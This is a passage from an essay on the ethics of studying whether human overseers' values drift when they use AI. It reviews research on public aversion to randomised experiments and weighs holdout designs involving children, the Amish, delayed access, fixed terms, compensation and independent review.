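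Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts. If everyone were served a dairy dessert, 30% would object, and the same is true of a peanut dessert. But 60% would object to an experiment that randomly serves one or the other, even if nobody dislikes experiments. They reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios and estimated how each person would have rated their less preferred policy. These estimates averaged 3.44, almost the same as the 3.48 average for the experiments.

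This reanalysis had to pair ratings from different people. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than people's own less preferred policy. So some people object to experiments themselves, although 37% of participants ranked the experiment as the best of the three options.

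Researchers still dispute how far experiment aversion generalises. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis found the aversion when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not in six studies with different wording, countries or response options. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that those six studies changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered, and that some of the studies' measures did show aversion.

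People may also support experiments that they hesitate to call moral. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways of encouraging poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% considered an experiment the most moral option, but 61% said they would choose one. When another group's choices could affect 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment. This second group could later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a personal reason to want the information, but this cannot explain the gap between 39% and 61% because those answers were hypothetical.

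A company should therefore expect some opposition but not treat it as proof that a holdout is wrong. Giving AI to every overseer is also an untested policy, and it puts any drift into the company's products without measuring it. *Terracotta*, which describes a tool for classroom research, makes the same point about teachers, who run an uncontrolled experiment whenever they try something new. Asking for consent would answer one common complaint, but Vogt, Heck and colleagues report in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that many people object even to experiments that obtain it.

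### Children and communities that already abstain

Researchers should not assign children to a holdout, even though in 20 years almost every adult will have grown up with AI unless someone kept it from them. A child cannot consent to falling behind classmates so that a company can have a baseline. When research will not benefit participants who are unable to consent, the Declaration of Helsinki allows it only if it cannot be done with people who can consent and if the risk and burden are minimal. A study of overseers does not meet the first condition, because adults can take part.

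Observing children whose parents already keep them away from AI is easier to justify, provided that both parent and child agree, because the researchers withhold nothing. They should not pay parents to keep doing so, because the money could outweigh the child's interests in the parents' decision.

Studying the Amish and other communities that restrict technology raises similar problems, because the results would mainly improve products these communities do not use. For medical research with vulnerable groups, the Declaration of Helsinki requires that the research meet the group's own needs and that the group stand to benefit. A company could follow the spirit of this rule by letting the community help choose the research questions. For example, an Amish church might want to know how much AI influence reaches its members through customers and suppliers. Paying the community as a whole is risky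 because leaders who received money for keeping a village free of AI would have a reason to stop members from changing their minds. Each person should consent separately and privately.

Zhou and colleagues found in interviews that many other non-users want to use AI but have nobody to teach them. It is hard to call it neutral observation when researchers watch such people go without help they could easily give. The worst precedent is the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis from 1932 to 1972 and withheld treatment long after penicillin became standard. Going without a chatbot is far less serious, but researchers who find people willing to learn should offer them lessons at the end of an agreed period.

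### Delays, fixed terms and independent review

Delayed access is the easiest form of withholding to defend. Collins points out in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* that pilots and gradual roll-outs already make many people wait. Choosing the order at random adds little to that burden. But the wait has to be short to remain fair, so this approach cannot show the effects of many years of exposure.

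A longer study could give holdout members fixed terms of, say, two years, then train them in AI and help them find work while a new group replaced them. The company could add up the changes from successive groups if it assumed that each new group changed as the previous one would have had it stayed. With 400 people in the exposed group and in each of two successive holdouts, the smallest reliably detectable drift would rise from about 3.1 points to 3.8. Finding replacements is the larger difficulty, because people who have never used AI are becoming rarer.

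Even temporary exclusion can hurt people. *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* discusses trials that gave money to some poor people but not others, and warns that those left out may find their exclusion unfair and feel worse because of it. It also lists researchers' responsibility for damage their experiments cause among the problems that development economists have neglected. A company should agree in advance to compensate any holdout member who loses a job because of the study.

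The company should not judge such claims, because it benefits if the study is cheap and finds no drift. An independent committee should approve the plan, monitor participants and have the power to stop the study. American rules on human research do not cover much of the research that private companies fund themselves, so a company might have to accept this oversight voluntarily.

The committee would also need a rule for when to stop the study. A drug trial can stop once its results would convince any open-minded doctor that one treatment is better. A gap in moral ratings cannot justify stopping, because it does not show which group's values are better. The committee should instead compare the two groups' income, health and loneliness every year, and lift the holdout's restrictions if its members are doing substantially worse. If the exposed overseers are doing worse, the committee should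 tell them and let them stop using AI without losing their jobs.
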